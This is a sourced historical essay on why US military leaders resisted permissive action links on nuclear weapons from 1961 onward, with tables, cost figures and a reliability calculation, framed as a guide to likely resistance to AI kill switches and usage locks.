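# Why the US military resisted permissive action links, and what that predicts about resistance to AI kill switches and usage locks

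## What is a permissive action link, and why was it imposed?

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. Nobody can arm the weapon without entering the right code, which normally comes from someone outside the unit that holds the weapon. US engineers built the first PALs around 1960 for American weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe. In June 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered PALs for all of these weapons, including those held by American troops.

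Many officers opposed the locks, and some forces went without them for decades. Their resistance matters today because governments and researchers now propose comparable controls for artificial intelligence (AI), such as powers to shut down a running system or locks on the chips it needs. An AI company under such a control would be in roughly the position of a missile unit in 1962, because an outside body would decide whether its system works. How much this comparison can predict depends first on what the locks did and what problem they were meant to solve.

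### How the lock works

A memorandum to Kennedy from the autumn of 1961, *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*, described what was then called the "permissive link". This was a combination lock that had to be opened before the warhead could be fired, and the weapon's custodians would receive the combination only when firing was authorised. Field commanders in Europe already had instructions not to fire, or even make final preparations, without specific authority from the American commander-in-chief there. But those instructions depended on obedience, whereas with the lock, a crew that chose to disobey would still lack the combination.

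The early hardware varied with the weapon. The papers attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), the order that imposed the locks, proposed an electromechanical lock for most aircraft bombs and for the warheads of longer-range missiles. This lock kept the weapon inoperable until it received a preset numerical code. For bombs that could not easily take this equipment, the planners chose a stopgap, a mechanical combination lock over the socket where a crew had to insert an arming plug. In early versions, according to Sandia, the weapons-engineering laboratory that developed the PAL, crews plugged separate coding equipment into the lock on the warhead. The physicist Richard Garwin (2015), in *Harold M. Agnew*, recalled that a pilot entered a four-digit code, later a six-digit one, while flying towards the target.

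The political scientist Vipin Narang classes the PAL as a "negative control," meaning that it prevents the people who possess a weapon from using it until someone unlocks it. Once the code has been sent and the lock is open, control passes to those people, and headquarters can no longer use the PAL to restrain them.

Any such block faces what War on the Rocks, crediting the political scientist Peter Feaver, calls the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and never otherwise. Measures that help meet one requirement can undermine the other. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017) gives the example of pre-delegation. Presidents from Dwight Eisenhower onwards authorised certain senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time for a presidential decision.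 This protects "always", because an enemy cannot prevent retaliation by killing the country's leaders or cutting its telephone lines. It weakens "never", because those commanders must hold everything needed to give a valid launch order, with no lock in the way. A PAL whose code is held at a distant headquarters strengthens "never" at the expense of "always". Feaver and Geers add a third requirement, that civilians control nuclear weapons far more tightly than conventional ones, and some measures that meet it make the other two harder to reconcile.

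### How custody passed to the armed services

In the first years of the nuclear age, the United States did not need such a lock because civilians kept the weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody, meaning physical possession of the weapons and responsibility for guarding them, to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, though the president could transfer weapons to the military.

The services wanted custody of nuclear weapons from the start, and the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) records the debate. In November 1947 General Brereton, who chaired the committee linking the services with the Commission, wrote that the forces could be ready at all times only if they had "actual custody of the completed weapons". Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, answered that the weapons were too complicated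 for soldiers to maintain. In May 1948 General Kenneth Nichols argued that the weapons had to be readily available in an emergency under a single military command, and that nobody could rely on the weapons unless the men who would use them in battle had handled, assembled and repaired them. Both generals were arguing for the "always" half of the dilemma more than ten years before anyone proposed a lock.

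The services gradually won custody of nuclear weapons, as shown in a chronology sent to McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, with Sam Belk's *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* (1961). In August 1950 some non-nuclear components went to bases in Britain. In June 1953 Eisenhower released nuclear components to match the non-nuclear parts the military already held. In 1955 he agreed to let the Commission keep the most powerful weapons, but a June 1956 procedure let military officers act as its custodians. By 1959, according to the Department of Defense, the services had full custody of every weapon at their own storage sites. The transfers the president approved for fiscal years 1960 and 1961 left the Commission with less than a tenth of the national stockpile.

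So possession no longer kept civilians in control of use. In Europe possession was slipping a stage further, from American forces to allied ones.

### What Congress found in Europe

In November and December 1960, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional body that oversaw nuclear matters, toured NATO bases. A State Department appraisal from about February 1961 records that they visited 15 nuclear weapons installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. The committee read American law as requiring the United States to keep custody and control of its weapons until hostilities began. At several bases, the members concluded that US custody and control existed in name only.

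The most acute case was quick reaction alert, the practice of keeping a few aircraft armed and ready to leave within minutes. Allied air forces kept American bombs on their own planes, with their own pilots standing by. At a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), Chet Holifield, who led the inspection, told General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that the United States had "technical custody" but for practical purposes had turned the weapons over to friendly nations. He called it "just a token custody on our part". Holifield worried that in an allied country with an unstable government or strong communist infiltration, someone might seize a weapon in what the hearing called a "Colonel's Revolt".

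Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, travelled with the party. In a 2005 interview for the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project, he said he found one American soldier, eighteen or nineteen years old, guarding four armed aircraft with a rifle. Agnew asked him what he would do if the four pilots ran out and climbed into their planes, and judged the arrangement ridiculous. In a documentary that Burr (2014) made public in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, Agnew adds that he advised the soldier to shoot at the bombs.

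These are recollections from more than forty years later, and the committee was not impartial. According to the State Department's appraisal, its members found "what many of them hoped to find". But the executive branch came close to agreeing with them on the main point. At the *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962), officials told the committee that detailed publicity about custody of the alert aircraft would be undesirable until the permissive link made American custody more effective. Kennedy also wondered whether control of the weapons assigned to allies "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records.

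The committee sent its findings to the new administration in a top-secret study early in 1961. It called the custody system "fictional" and asked for new means of arming and disarming weapons to prevent misuse. It also wanted at least two American guards with every weapon in transit, a duplicate communications network, and no missile sites in Turkey. The other measures would have tightened custody in the old sense, by adding guards or moving weapons. Only the new arming device would let Washington leave a bomb under an allied aircraft and still decide whether it could explode.

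### From a trial unit to a halt in shipments

Holifield credited the idea of an electronic lock to Agnew. In 1960 the committee had asked two consultants, Agnew and the physicist John Foster, to look into such devices. Garwin notes that Fred Iklé and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, had already proposed a code-operated control in 1958, though Agnew learned of their report only in 2012.

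Agnew took the problem to Donald Cotter, who had been Sandia's project engineer for the Mark 7, the bomb on the alert aircraft. Sandia's engineers built a trial unit, and the two men demonstrated it to the committee, but it did not work properly. Agnew said that a green light came on where they had rehearsed a red one, so they changed their commentary to match and did not mention the fault. James Ramey, the committee's staff director, pushed the project forward. Garwin gives the device's original name as "preventive action link", though the committee was still writing "Prescribed Action Link" in the summer of 1962. He says that the change to "permissive" did much to overcome military opposition.

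One Air Force general, John D. Stevenson, saw an advantage in the lock. He reasoned that a commander had to keep weapons without locks under guard in one place, but could spread locked weapons out without worrying that somebody would use them.

About 500 warheads had gone to Europe for allied forces before Kennedy took office on 20 January 1961. His administration then halted substantial shipments for more than a year while officials studied custody and control. The Berlin crisis in the summer of 1961 added urgency. Kennedy asked Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, for stronger safeguards in Europe, and the task force that responded recommended giving priority to the permissive link.

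The halt ended before any lock was in place, though the promise of locks had made the shipments easier to defend. At the White House briefing on 1 May 1962, Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, told the committee that about 1,000 more warheads would go out without waiting for the locks to be installed, bringing the total to roughly 1,580 by July. Kennedy had attached conditions: top priority for locks on the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, no new weapons for Turkish strike aircraft, and no two-stage weapons (the more powerful hydrogen type) on any alert aircraft, American or allied. Gilpatric's military reasons for the shipments were that General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander in Europe, wanted forces of his own that could strike Soviet targets from the air, and that the Soviet units facing the allies already had nuclear weapons. His political reason was that Washington had sold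 its allies aircraft and missiles designed for nuclear warheads and now felt bound to supply the warheads, an order of events he admitted was "putting the cart before the horse".

### Wiesner's memorandum

Four weeks later Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, sent the president a review of what the locks could do and what they would cost. The memorandum, dated 29 May 1962, set out four aims that a lock might serve, in rising order of technical difficulty:

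1. to guard against a single mentally disturbed person;
2. to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a period of high tension or in combat;
4. to make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it by force.

Wiesner thought existing measures already met part of the first aim. The fourth would require further work on weapons that destroy themselves when tampered with. He declined to judge the legal question, but concluded that the best available equipment would give "probably decisive" protection against a disturbed individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops under pressure. The memorandum also briefly addressed fears about reliability and communications.

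Which weapons need a lock depends on what the lock is meant to prevent. If the danger is a coup in an allied country or a breach of the law on possession, the weapons in allied hands need locks. American units need them as much as German ones if the danger is a frightened or reckless officer in battle. Wiesner's five options, for which the White House papers give dates and costs, widen from allied weapons to include American ones.

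| Option | Weapons to receive locks | Installation complete | Total cost ($ million) | Cost in fiscal 1963 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey; bombs for allied aircraft normally on quick reaction alert | June 1963 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| II | All weapons for allied NATO forces, except those for British delivery systems based in Britain | October 1963 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
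| III | All weapons for allied NATO forces | December 1963 | 10.2 | 8.7 |
| IV | Option III plus American weapons committed and dispersed to NATO, except those on American systems based in Britain | March 1964 | 15.2 | 10.7 |
| V | Option IV plus American weapons based in Britain and those for carrier aircraft in European waters | August 1964 | 23.4 | 10.7 |

Options I to III exclude weapons that American forces would deliver. Option V costs $13.2 million more than Option III, so more than half of its $23.4 million cost is for locking those weapons. Wiesner considered even the full sum small and advised Kennedy to decide on broad policy grounds. The estimate may have been low. Garwin, who worked on the programme with Wiesner, recalled a later calculation of $140 million, based on $20,000 for each of 7,000 weapons. At $20,000 each, Wiesner's $23.4 million would have covered fewer than 1,200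 weapons, so either the price or the number of weapons must have grown considerably.

### The order of 6 June 1962

Kennedy chose Option V. National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160), signed on 6 June 1962, committed the government to buy devices for all weapons "now dispersed and to be dispersed to NATO commands", for both American and allied forces. It required the Secretary of Defense to draw up an installation schedule and the Atomic Energy Commission to begin urgent research on more advanced locks. It did not cover weapons outside the NATO commands, including those for bombers and missiles in the United States.

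The order gives no reason for including American forces, but Holifield's remarks to Lemnitzer that September suggest one. Officials at the White House, the Pentagon and the State Department had been pressing for American and allied units in NATO to follow the same nuclear rules. Under this principle, they had already removed two-stage weapons from American alert aircraft because they would not give them to allied ones. Requiring locks only for allied forces would have shown the allies that Washington did not trust them. Wiesner's third aim gives another reason, since it refers to "our own or allied military forces."

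The committee that had asked for the locks did not want them on weapons wholly in American hands. Holifield told Lemnitzer that the administration "went a little bit further than we had anticipated", and that locks on such weapons aboard American ships could cause delay for no benefit. The committee had set out to guard against saboteurs, spies and an ally's rebellious colonel, not to restrain American commanders. By the time the administration asked Congress for $23.3 million for the programme, it had also become a control on the American military, and its original sponsors were among its doubters.

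### Usage locks and kill switches

A control like this involves two parties. The operator holds and runs the system from day to day. In 1962 this was a missile battery or an air squadron, and with AI it is a company serving a model or a customer using one. The key-holder is an outside body whose consent the system needs in order to work, or which can order it to stop.

A permissive action link (PAL) is a usage lock, a control that blocks some or all use until the key-holder permits it. A kill switch leaves a system running until someone stops it. The two fail in opposite ways, although people often speak of them as one thing. If a missile unit loses contact with headquarters before the unlock code arrives, it cannot fire its weapon. If an AI company loses contact with a regulator that holds only a kill switch, its model keeps running. An operator who fears being cut off therefore has more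 to fear from a usage lock, while a key-holder who fears being ignored gets less protection from a kill switch.

How much a usage lock restrains the operator also depends on who holds the number that opens it. Wiesner's memorandum allowed any level of command to hold it. If circumstances required, the American custodial officer beside the weapon could have it, which would restore the previous state of readiness. This arrangement would still stop a Belgian or German pilot, because the custodian belonged to another country's army. In an American unit whose own officer had the number, the people operating the weapon would also control the lock.

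## What did military leaders say against the locks?

Military leaders' objections to the locks narrowed between 1961 and 1962. In the spring of 1961, a year before Kennedy's order, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) said the weapons in Europe didn't need them. By September 1962, after Kennedy had signed the order, their chairman accepted locks on weapons that allies might seize but objected to them on weapons that only Americans handled. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines all disliked the idea, as did General Norstad in Europe and General Thomas Power, who led the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's long-range nuclear force.

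### Safety against readiness

The Chiefs were responding to a proposal by Marvin Stern, a Defense Department official. On 22 March 1961 he sent Gilpatric a memorandum on the weapons available to NATO forces, in which he suggested an "interlock", an early name for the same idea. Stern had just spent six months studying the danger of nuclear accidents. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern*, he cites a B-52 bomber that lost a wing over North Carolina on 24 January 1961. As one of its nuclear weapons fell out, lanyards tripped safety devices into the armed position.

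The Chiefs stated their view nearly two months after Stern's memorandum. The source for their wording is a critic, the State Department lawyer John Pender, who compared the two positions in the department's *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961). According to Pender, they started from the premise that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness". They called the weapons "adequately safe" within the limits of their operational requirements and concluded that the programme needed no changes.

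Under this premise, the always/never dilemma is a strict trade-off, and the only choice is how much readiness to give up for a given amount of safety. The Chiefs thought the balance was already about right for the weapons in Europe.

Pender replied that the premise "begs the question". He considered what two versions of the interlock would do in each of the three situations that had worried Stern. The first version was a mechanical lock, which seemed to be available or nearly available. The second was an electronic lock that would receive its signal independently of the existing communications network.

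| Danger | Mechanical lock | Electronic lock with its own signal |
|---|---|---|
| A local commander with poor communications decides he cannot wait, and fires without an order | Little help | Prevents it |
| No order arrives, and the enemy destroys the unit before it can fire | Little help | Some help, because the arming of the warhead could itself serve as a final warning or an order to fire |
| Allied troops seize a weapon and use it | Prevents it or makes it less likely | Prevents it |

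The Chiefs' premise did not hold for the electronic lock, which would add to both safety and readiness because it would stop a commander from firing too early and could also help him fire in time. But Pender conceded that this lock was some years away. The premise was closer to the truth for the mechanical lock, which did nothing directly to help a crew fire when ordered. The mechanical lock could still help indirectly if commanders spread their weapons out, as General Stevenson expected, because scattered weapons are harder to destroy in one attack.

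Pender also objected to the phrase "adequately safe". The military set the operational requirements and then judged the weapons safe enough given those requirements. An outsider could not tell from this judgment where, or how far, the military had compromised on safety. Such a claim is hard to refute, because the military can describe any remaining risk as necessary for the mission.

### Discipline and the chain of command

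According to Pender, the Chiefs were suspicious of anything that might let someone bypass the established chain of command. He did not explain how a lock would do this, but his own enthusiasm for the device suggests that the concern was presidential control. He wrote that an electronic lock, carried to its conclusion, might allow the president himself to control the final arming of the weapons. This appealed to people who wanted firmer civilian control, but for a theatre commander it meant that Washington could decide whether a particular battery's weapons worked, whatever he had ordered.

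Stern's memorandum seemed to assume that the interlock would not change the normal chain of command. Wiesner's review a year later made that partly true by letting any level of command hold the code. If the theatre headquarters held it, the general in charge would lose no authority to Washington and would gain new control over his subordinates. How far the lock bypassed the chain of command therefore depended on who held the code, which the engineers could not settle.

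The Chiefs also appealed to trust. They wanted to weigh operational needs against considerations such as mutual trust within NATO and faith in military command and discipline. The Joint Staff, which worked for the Chiefs, expressed similar confidence in a briefing for Bundy on 8 September 1962. The scripts, which Lemnitzer, the chairman, forwarded as *Joint Chiefs of Staff Briefing NATO Nuclear Capabilities and Problem Areas* (1962), stress that the president had to authorise any use of American weapons, and that existing "administrative and physical safeguards assure this control". An officer who believed this would have seen little reason to put a lock on an American weapon, because he would already have trusted the people handling it to follow orders.

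One reply is that an obedient officer can still fire by mistake. Stern pointed out that Lincoln Air Force Base was only 40 miles from Strategic Air Command headquarters in Omaha. If a weapon exploded by accident at the airfield next to the headquarters, an aircraft commander on alert at Lincoln might see the mushroom cloud and mistake it for an attack. Pender imagined a local commander abroad who made the same mistake and launched his weapons to save them from destruction. More discipline would not have stopped either officer, because both would have believed they were doing their duty.

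The general tenor of the Chiefs' paper disconcerted Pender because it left him feeling that most commanders who thought they were under attack would use their weapons almost automatically, without waiting for the president. This was an impression, and he was not neutral, since he was arguing that the State Department deserved a say in how the weapons were deployed. He also noticed that the Chiefs said custodial units could destroy weapons about to fall into enemy hands, but gave no such assurance about seizure by allies.

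The final objection in the 1961 papers was about who should weigh law, politics and trust. The Chiefs accepted that all three mattered, but they regarded the weight given to each as primarily a military judgement. Pender proposed instead that the military identify what readiness required, other departments judge which drawbacks were acceptable in their own fields, and the president settle disagreements. As evidence that the military was deciding too much, he noted that the Chiefs had cited political grounds for giving certain Turkish forces nuclear weapons on alert, without referring the question to the State Department.

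This objection would have applied even if the lock had worked perfectly. Kennedy simply overruled it in his order of June 1962.

### Lemnitzer's line between allied and American weapons

General Lemnitzer met informally with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy on 18 September 1962, three months after the order. He was about to leave for Paris to succeed Norstad and command the forces that were to receive the locks. The following month he personally approved handwritten corrections to the committee's transcript, *Executive Session* (1962), so it reflects what he was willing to leave on record.

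He no longer argued that the weapons needed no lock. He said that the Chiefs understood the device's purpose and that it was useful in certain areas. But he worried that the government might move too fast in other areas, or move at all where weapons were strictly in American custody and no outsider could get hold of them. He thought the lock should prevent misuse by other nationals but leave commanders enough flexibility to use the weapons when needed. He warned that "We can be disarmed, in effect" if the government hurried through a device that kept commanders from using them.

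His main example was communications, which he expected to be "tenuous" in a nuclear war. He did not want American forces with nuclear weapons in hand to find them "inoperative because of destruction of a headquarters" or because a line had failed.

Nobody at the session argued with the general. "I am glad to hear you say that," Holifield answered. He complained that the order went too far and said the members had wanted the lock used "in a discriminatory way", not as a general fail-safe. They supported locks on weapons assigned to NATO but were concerned about a decision to fit them to every weapon system before anyone had experience of operating them. Senator John Pastore applauded everything the general had said. The officials who might have defended the wider programme, from the Defense and State Departments and the Atomic Energy Commission, were not due to appear until that afternoon.

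The two men agreed because both were worried about a weapon in foreign or hostile hands. That concern leaves out Stern's hasty commander and Wiesner's American unit under pressure in battle, the cases that might justify a lock on an American weapon.

Holifield also asked about uniformity, the administration's principle that American and allied units should follow the same nuclear rules. Several committee members had written to Kennedy on 14 May 1962 to reject it. Lemnitzer, who had helped draft the NATO treaty, agreed with them. He said that if uniformity had been a main criterion, the alliance would have fifteen strategic air forces, whereas each member was supposed to contribute what it could do best.

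Bundy had made the administration's case in May at the *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, where he argued that NATO forces with the same missions should have the same kinds of weapons. He conceded that this principle was not absolute, but he feared that without a single nuclear position the alliance would break up into separate national nuclear forces. Lemnitzer's answer does not fully meet this argument, because fifteen countries can own very different forces and still follow one rule about who may arm a nuclear weapon.

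Before he left, Lemnitzer described the general problem as a "dilemma of adequate control on one hand" and enough responsiveness and flexibility on the other. This was milder than the Chiefs' 1961 paper, which had used the conflict as a reason to change nothing. Lemnitzer treated it as something able people might solve.

### Would the locks work in a war?

Lemnitzer's complaint about a hurried device had some merit. The programme was to run on a crash basis, using what Wiesner called "development quality hardware". In the memorandum attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), Wiesner admitted that the equipment had shortcomings. He still thought it would not make the weapons less reliable, because it was simple and because of how technicians would install it, and he said this was now generally agreed. The memorandum gives no test results, so his reply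 rested on the judgement of the people he had consulted.

General Maxwell Taylor's *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* (1962) also shows how simple the early equipment was. It describes two projects that Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, had examined on a visit to the Atomic Energy Commission's installations. Sandia's combination lock would be ready for the Jupiter missiles that autumn. It guarded against deliberate misuse but not against tampering or sabotage, and it would delay an intruder who knew how to take a warhead apart by only two to four hours. The weapons laboratory at Livermore was designing a system to deal with a seizure by an ally, a disturbed individual, a thief, and a saboteur who wanted to fire or disable the weapon. That system would be complex, would take several years to perfect, and could not be added to old weapons.

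Wiesner's claim about reliability was therefore plausible for the Sandia lock, which had little in it that could fail, but this simplicity also meant weaker protection. A delay of two to four hours might be enough for guards to recover a stolen warhead, but it would be far too long for a cut-off crew that wanted to force its own lock during an attack.

Some of the military's complaints were about whether the device suited particular weapons, and engineers could address those. The Joint Staff told Bundy that Sandia was making rapid progress on devices that met more of the military's requirements. After two Sandia technicians joined a survey of NATO weapon systems, the laboratory developed and demonstrated a new device within six weeks. But Wiesner had no specific hardware to offer for the Davy Crockett, a particularly difficult case because the missile was so small and might be deployed so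 far forward.

Wiesner accepted the central fact behind Lemnitzer's objection about communications, that the weapon would not work if the number did not arrive from a higher headquarters. He called this a "communication and management problem" that could be very simple or very complex. It would be simpler if the number was held at a nearby headquarters rather than a distant one, and harder if different weapons had separate numbers. In its simplest form, he wrote, the procedure should be possible wherever a headquarters could transmit an order to fire, an ability that any system of control presumably required already. If that failed, the government could still release the number to the custodian in the field.

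The first of these replies depended on orders getting through, which was doubtful in 1962. Holifield recalled that one base the committee visited relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris. Lemnitzer said improvements would be working before the end of the year. Taylor noted that the more advanced lock would need a special communications network to get the code to the weapon in time.

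By then, McNamara had ordered a study of the communications links between each nuclear weapon site and the American headquarters in Europe. According to Lemnitzer's briefing scripts, the headquarters also had to send unannounced, simulated release messages through the normal channels and report the results, which the Joint Staff expected by 1 October. So when Lemnitzer testified, the government was still finding out how reliably a code would reach the people who needed it. His objection was reasonable given the evidence available, and Wiesner's reply was more about what a working system could do than what the existing one did.

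### An example with 1,000 weapons

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why the loss of the headquarters was a more serious objection than a faulty lock. Suppose a force has 1,000 weapons, each lock jams once in 1,000 uses, and one headquarters holds all the codes. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that an attack destroys the headquarters before it can send the codes.

- Jammed locks cost 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 weapon on average.
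- A lost headquarters costs 1,000 × 10% = 100 weapons on average.

The averages understate the difference between jammed locks and missing codes. Jams happen one at a time, and if they are independent, there is less than a 1% chance that five or more of the 1,000 locks will fail. Missing codes disable no weapons unless the headquarters is lost, and then all 1,000 stay locked at once. A perfect lock would save about one weapon. The lock would have to jam once in every ten uses to disable as many weapons, on average, as the missing codes.

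The enemy also partly determines the 10%. Without locks, an attacker who wants to stop the force from firing has to find and destroy 1,000 weapons or break the chain that carries the order to fire. If the weapons are locked and all the codes are in one building, that building becomes a very attractive target.

The table puts Wiesner's point about management in the same terms. It compares four ways of holding the codes if each headquarters has an independent 10% chance of being lost.

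| Who holds the codes | Weapons left locked, on average | Chance that all 1,000 stay locked | Can a custodian open the lock alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One headquarters holds all of them | 100 | 10% | No |
| Two headquarters each hold all of them | 10 | 1% | No |
| Ten headquarters each hold the codes for 100 weapons | 100 | 1 in 10 billion | No |
| Every custodian has the code for one weapon before the attack | 0 | 0% | Yes |

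A second headquarters with a full set of codes cuts the expected loss by nine-tenths and still keeps the codes away from the units. That figure generously assumes that the two headquarters would fail independently, when a nuclear attack would probably aim at both in the same hour. Dividing the codes among ten headquarters leaves the average loss the same as with one headquarters but makes it very unlikely that the whole force will fail together.

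Early release, Wiesner's last resort, does best on readiness. It saves the full 100 weapons and leaves only the one expected jam, but the lock no longer restrains anyone who has the number. Suppose that each of the 1,000 custodians has a 1 in 10,000 chance of arming a weapon without authority during the crisis. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5%. On these numbers, early release replaces a 10% chance that no weapon works with a 9.5% chance that somebody arms one without permission. The number of weapons affected doesn't determine which is worse, because a single unauthorised explosion might start the war that the force exists to deter. Early release would be less risky for weapons assigned to allies, where the custodian and the pilot serve different countries, than in an all-American unit.

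Timing makes the choice harder. If the president waits until an attack is certain, headquarters may be destroyed before it can release the codes. Releasing them earlier, on a warning or during a period of high tension, unlocks the weapons when frightened officers are most likely to make mistakes. That is also when Wiesner's third aim, preventing unauthorised use by troops under pressure, matters most.

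The example also assumes, as Wiesner's memorandum helps show, that someone could properly have used the 100 weapons without hearing from the lost headquarters. A unit that loses its headquarters loses the order to fire as well as the code, and under the rules in force, a crew without an order was not supposed to fire, with or without a lock. An order might still arrive by another route, or a senior commander might hold pre-delegated authority. For units with neither an order nor such authority, the lock took away only the physical ability to fire without permission.

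## How did the services comply, delay or escape, and what brought them round?

Kennedy's order of June 1962 overruled the military's objections, but resistance continued. The services took about fourteen years to put locks on all their tactical nuclear weapons (shorter-range weapons meant for the battlefield). The Navy's missile submarines had no comparable control until the late 1990s. The table shows when each force's crews first needed a code from outside.

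| Force | In the option Kennedy ordered? | Control | Complete by | Years after the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical weapons | Only those for NATO commands | PAL on the weapon | About 1976 | 14 |
| Strategic bombers | No | Coded switch that blocks release | 1976 or 1977 | 14 to 15 |
| Minuteman missiles | No | Enabling code sent with the launch order | 1977 | 15 |
| Ballistic missile submarines | No | Trident Coded Control Device | 1997, according to a 1995 report | 35 |

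In most of these cases, the services were not disobeying an order by waiting. Kennedy's instruction covered only weapons for the NATO commands, so Strategic Air Command and the submarine force could go without locks until told otherwise. Late adoption is therefore evidence of slow compliance only for the NATO weapons.

### Weapons in Europe

*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes a crash programme that lasted several years. Stevens, a retired Sandia engineer, did not work on the first PALs and relied on documents and on colleagues who had. By his account, kits for adding the locks were available to the Air Force units with custody of the missiles about seven months after the Atomic Energy Commission authorised the money. Donald Cotter and his colleague Leon Smith flew to Washington with about 25 pounds of locks, controllers and batteries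 to show officials. They later went to Europe to help officers work out how to manage the codes and release them on the president's authority.

Some weapons had PALs by the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, according to a literature survey hosted by Columbia University. The Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not, although Kennedy had given them top priority that spring, so he had to rely on troops obeying orders. On his instructions, the Joint Chiefs ordered the American commander in Turkey to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without Kennedy's explicit permission. Popular accounts that say PAL installation was finished in September 1962 therefore cannot be right.

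The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme that status on 22 March 1963. This rating normally puts a programme ahead of others for scarce parts and factory time, so the delay at this stage probably had as much to do with equipment as with reluctance. Wiesner's schedule called for the last locks to be in place by August 1964. President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, an online collection of records on nuclear command, lists a July 1964 letter from the Deputy Secretary of Defense to Bundy about the "modified installation" of PALs on various weapons. The description suggests that the plan had changed by then but does not specify how.

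Ten years after Wiesner's deadline, the services still had not finished installing PALs. In 1974 fighting broke out between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, and Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger learned that many tactical nuclear weapons had no PAL. He also learned that some of the two countries' commanders wanted those weapons, which was close to the danger Holifield had described in 1962. The services needed two more years to finish. If the unlocked weapons were in Greece and Turkey, Kennedy's order had gone unfulfilled there for twelve years, but the order had never applied to weapons in Asia or the United States.

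Even after that, many of the locks were the simplest kind. In 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks, which dated from 1962 and were meant as a stopgap.

The option Kennedy chose also covered weapons for American carrier aircraft in European waters, but these seem to have escaped the requirement. According to the Columbia University survey, Navy weapons have no active PAL at sea. The Navy activates a PAL only when it brings a weapon ashore, and only on types such as nuclear depth charges. It is unclear when the carrier weapons left the programme. Holifield had opposed locks aboard American ships.

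### Minuteman missiles and bombers

The Air Force first deployed the Minuteman, a long-range missile kept in silos in the United States, in late 1962. *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), a Department of Defense memorandum of 10 August, postponed any decision on locks until officials had considered a feasibility report.

A silo missile needs a different kind of lock from a bomb. According to *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020), technicians open the PAL in a silo-based or submarine-launched warhead before they mount it on the missile. After that, any coded restraint on the crew has to come from the launch system. Minuteman uses an enabling code, which prepares the missile to accept a launch command. War on the Rocks distinguishes enabling codes from authentication codes, which prove that an order comes from someone entitled to give it. A crew whose members agree to disobey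 can launch without an authenticated order, but not without the enabling code.

Control of the bombers long depended on orders and the people who gave them. One general who served under Thomas Power at Strategic Air Command later recalled worrying that Power "was not stable" and could, under certain conditions, launch the force. By the early 1970s officials had recognised the danger from insiders, so the Air Force installed controls on its bombers and strategic missiles by 1976 or 1977. The Columbia University survey takes these dates from a private message from Bruce Blair, a former missile officer and first author of *Right of Launch*, so they are not independent of his account of Minuteman.

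The bomber control is a coded switch that stops a crew from releasing an armed weapon. When the later B-1 bomber takes off on alert, its PALs are already unlocked, but the crew cannot use the weapons until an authorisation code arrives. The B-1 lacks the equipment that some other aircraft have for operating PALs from the cockpit, apparently to save money.

### Did Strategic Air Command set the Minuteman codes to zeros?

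In January 2004 McNamara told Blair that, as Secretary of Defense, he had personally seen to it that the Minuteman missiles got their locks. Blair replied that the locks had been there but that everyone knew the combination. McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, reported this conversation and made the code famous. He wrote that Strategic Air Command had quietly set the locks to eight zeros, because it worried less about unauthorised launches than about the locks obstructing authorised ones. The launch checklist required crews to check that no other digit had been dialled in by accident. By his account, the locks stayed at zeros until 1977. Blair knew the equipment first-hand. According to the National Park Service, he served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, where he was responsible for ten Minuteman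 II missiles and was backup for 40 more.

The House Armed Services Committee later asked whether the story was true. The Air Force answered that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM" (a Minuteman missile), according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), which relied on a report in *Foreign Policy*. Blair (2015) responded with evidence from the military's own documents:

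- Under the technical manual in force in June 1973, crews normally kept the eight code switches at 00000000.
- In that manual's launch checklist, a crew member turned a switch to enable the missiles, and no step called for entering a code.
- Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 records a plan to end the launch centres' "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from them. From then on, the code would arrive with the launch order.
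- The manual of March 1978 included a new step in which a crew member entered an unlock code.

This is strong evidence that crews before 1977 could enable their missiles without a number sent from outside, but weaker evidence that the zeros were the code. In the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the panel that sent the enabling command. The real code may have been inside the equipment, and the zeros may have been just the switches' normal resting position. In that case the Air Force's sentence would be accurate, even though crews had everything they needed to enable the missiles. It would also be accurate if it meant only that no crew had ever enabled a missile to fire it in war. Blair rejects the idea that the real code was elsewhere and maintains that the missiles would not have accepted a launch command without the eight zeros.

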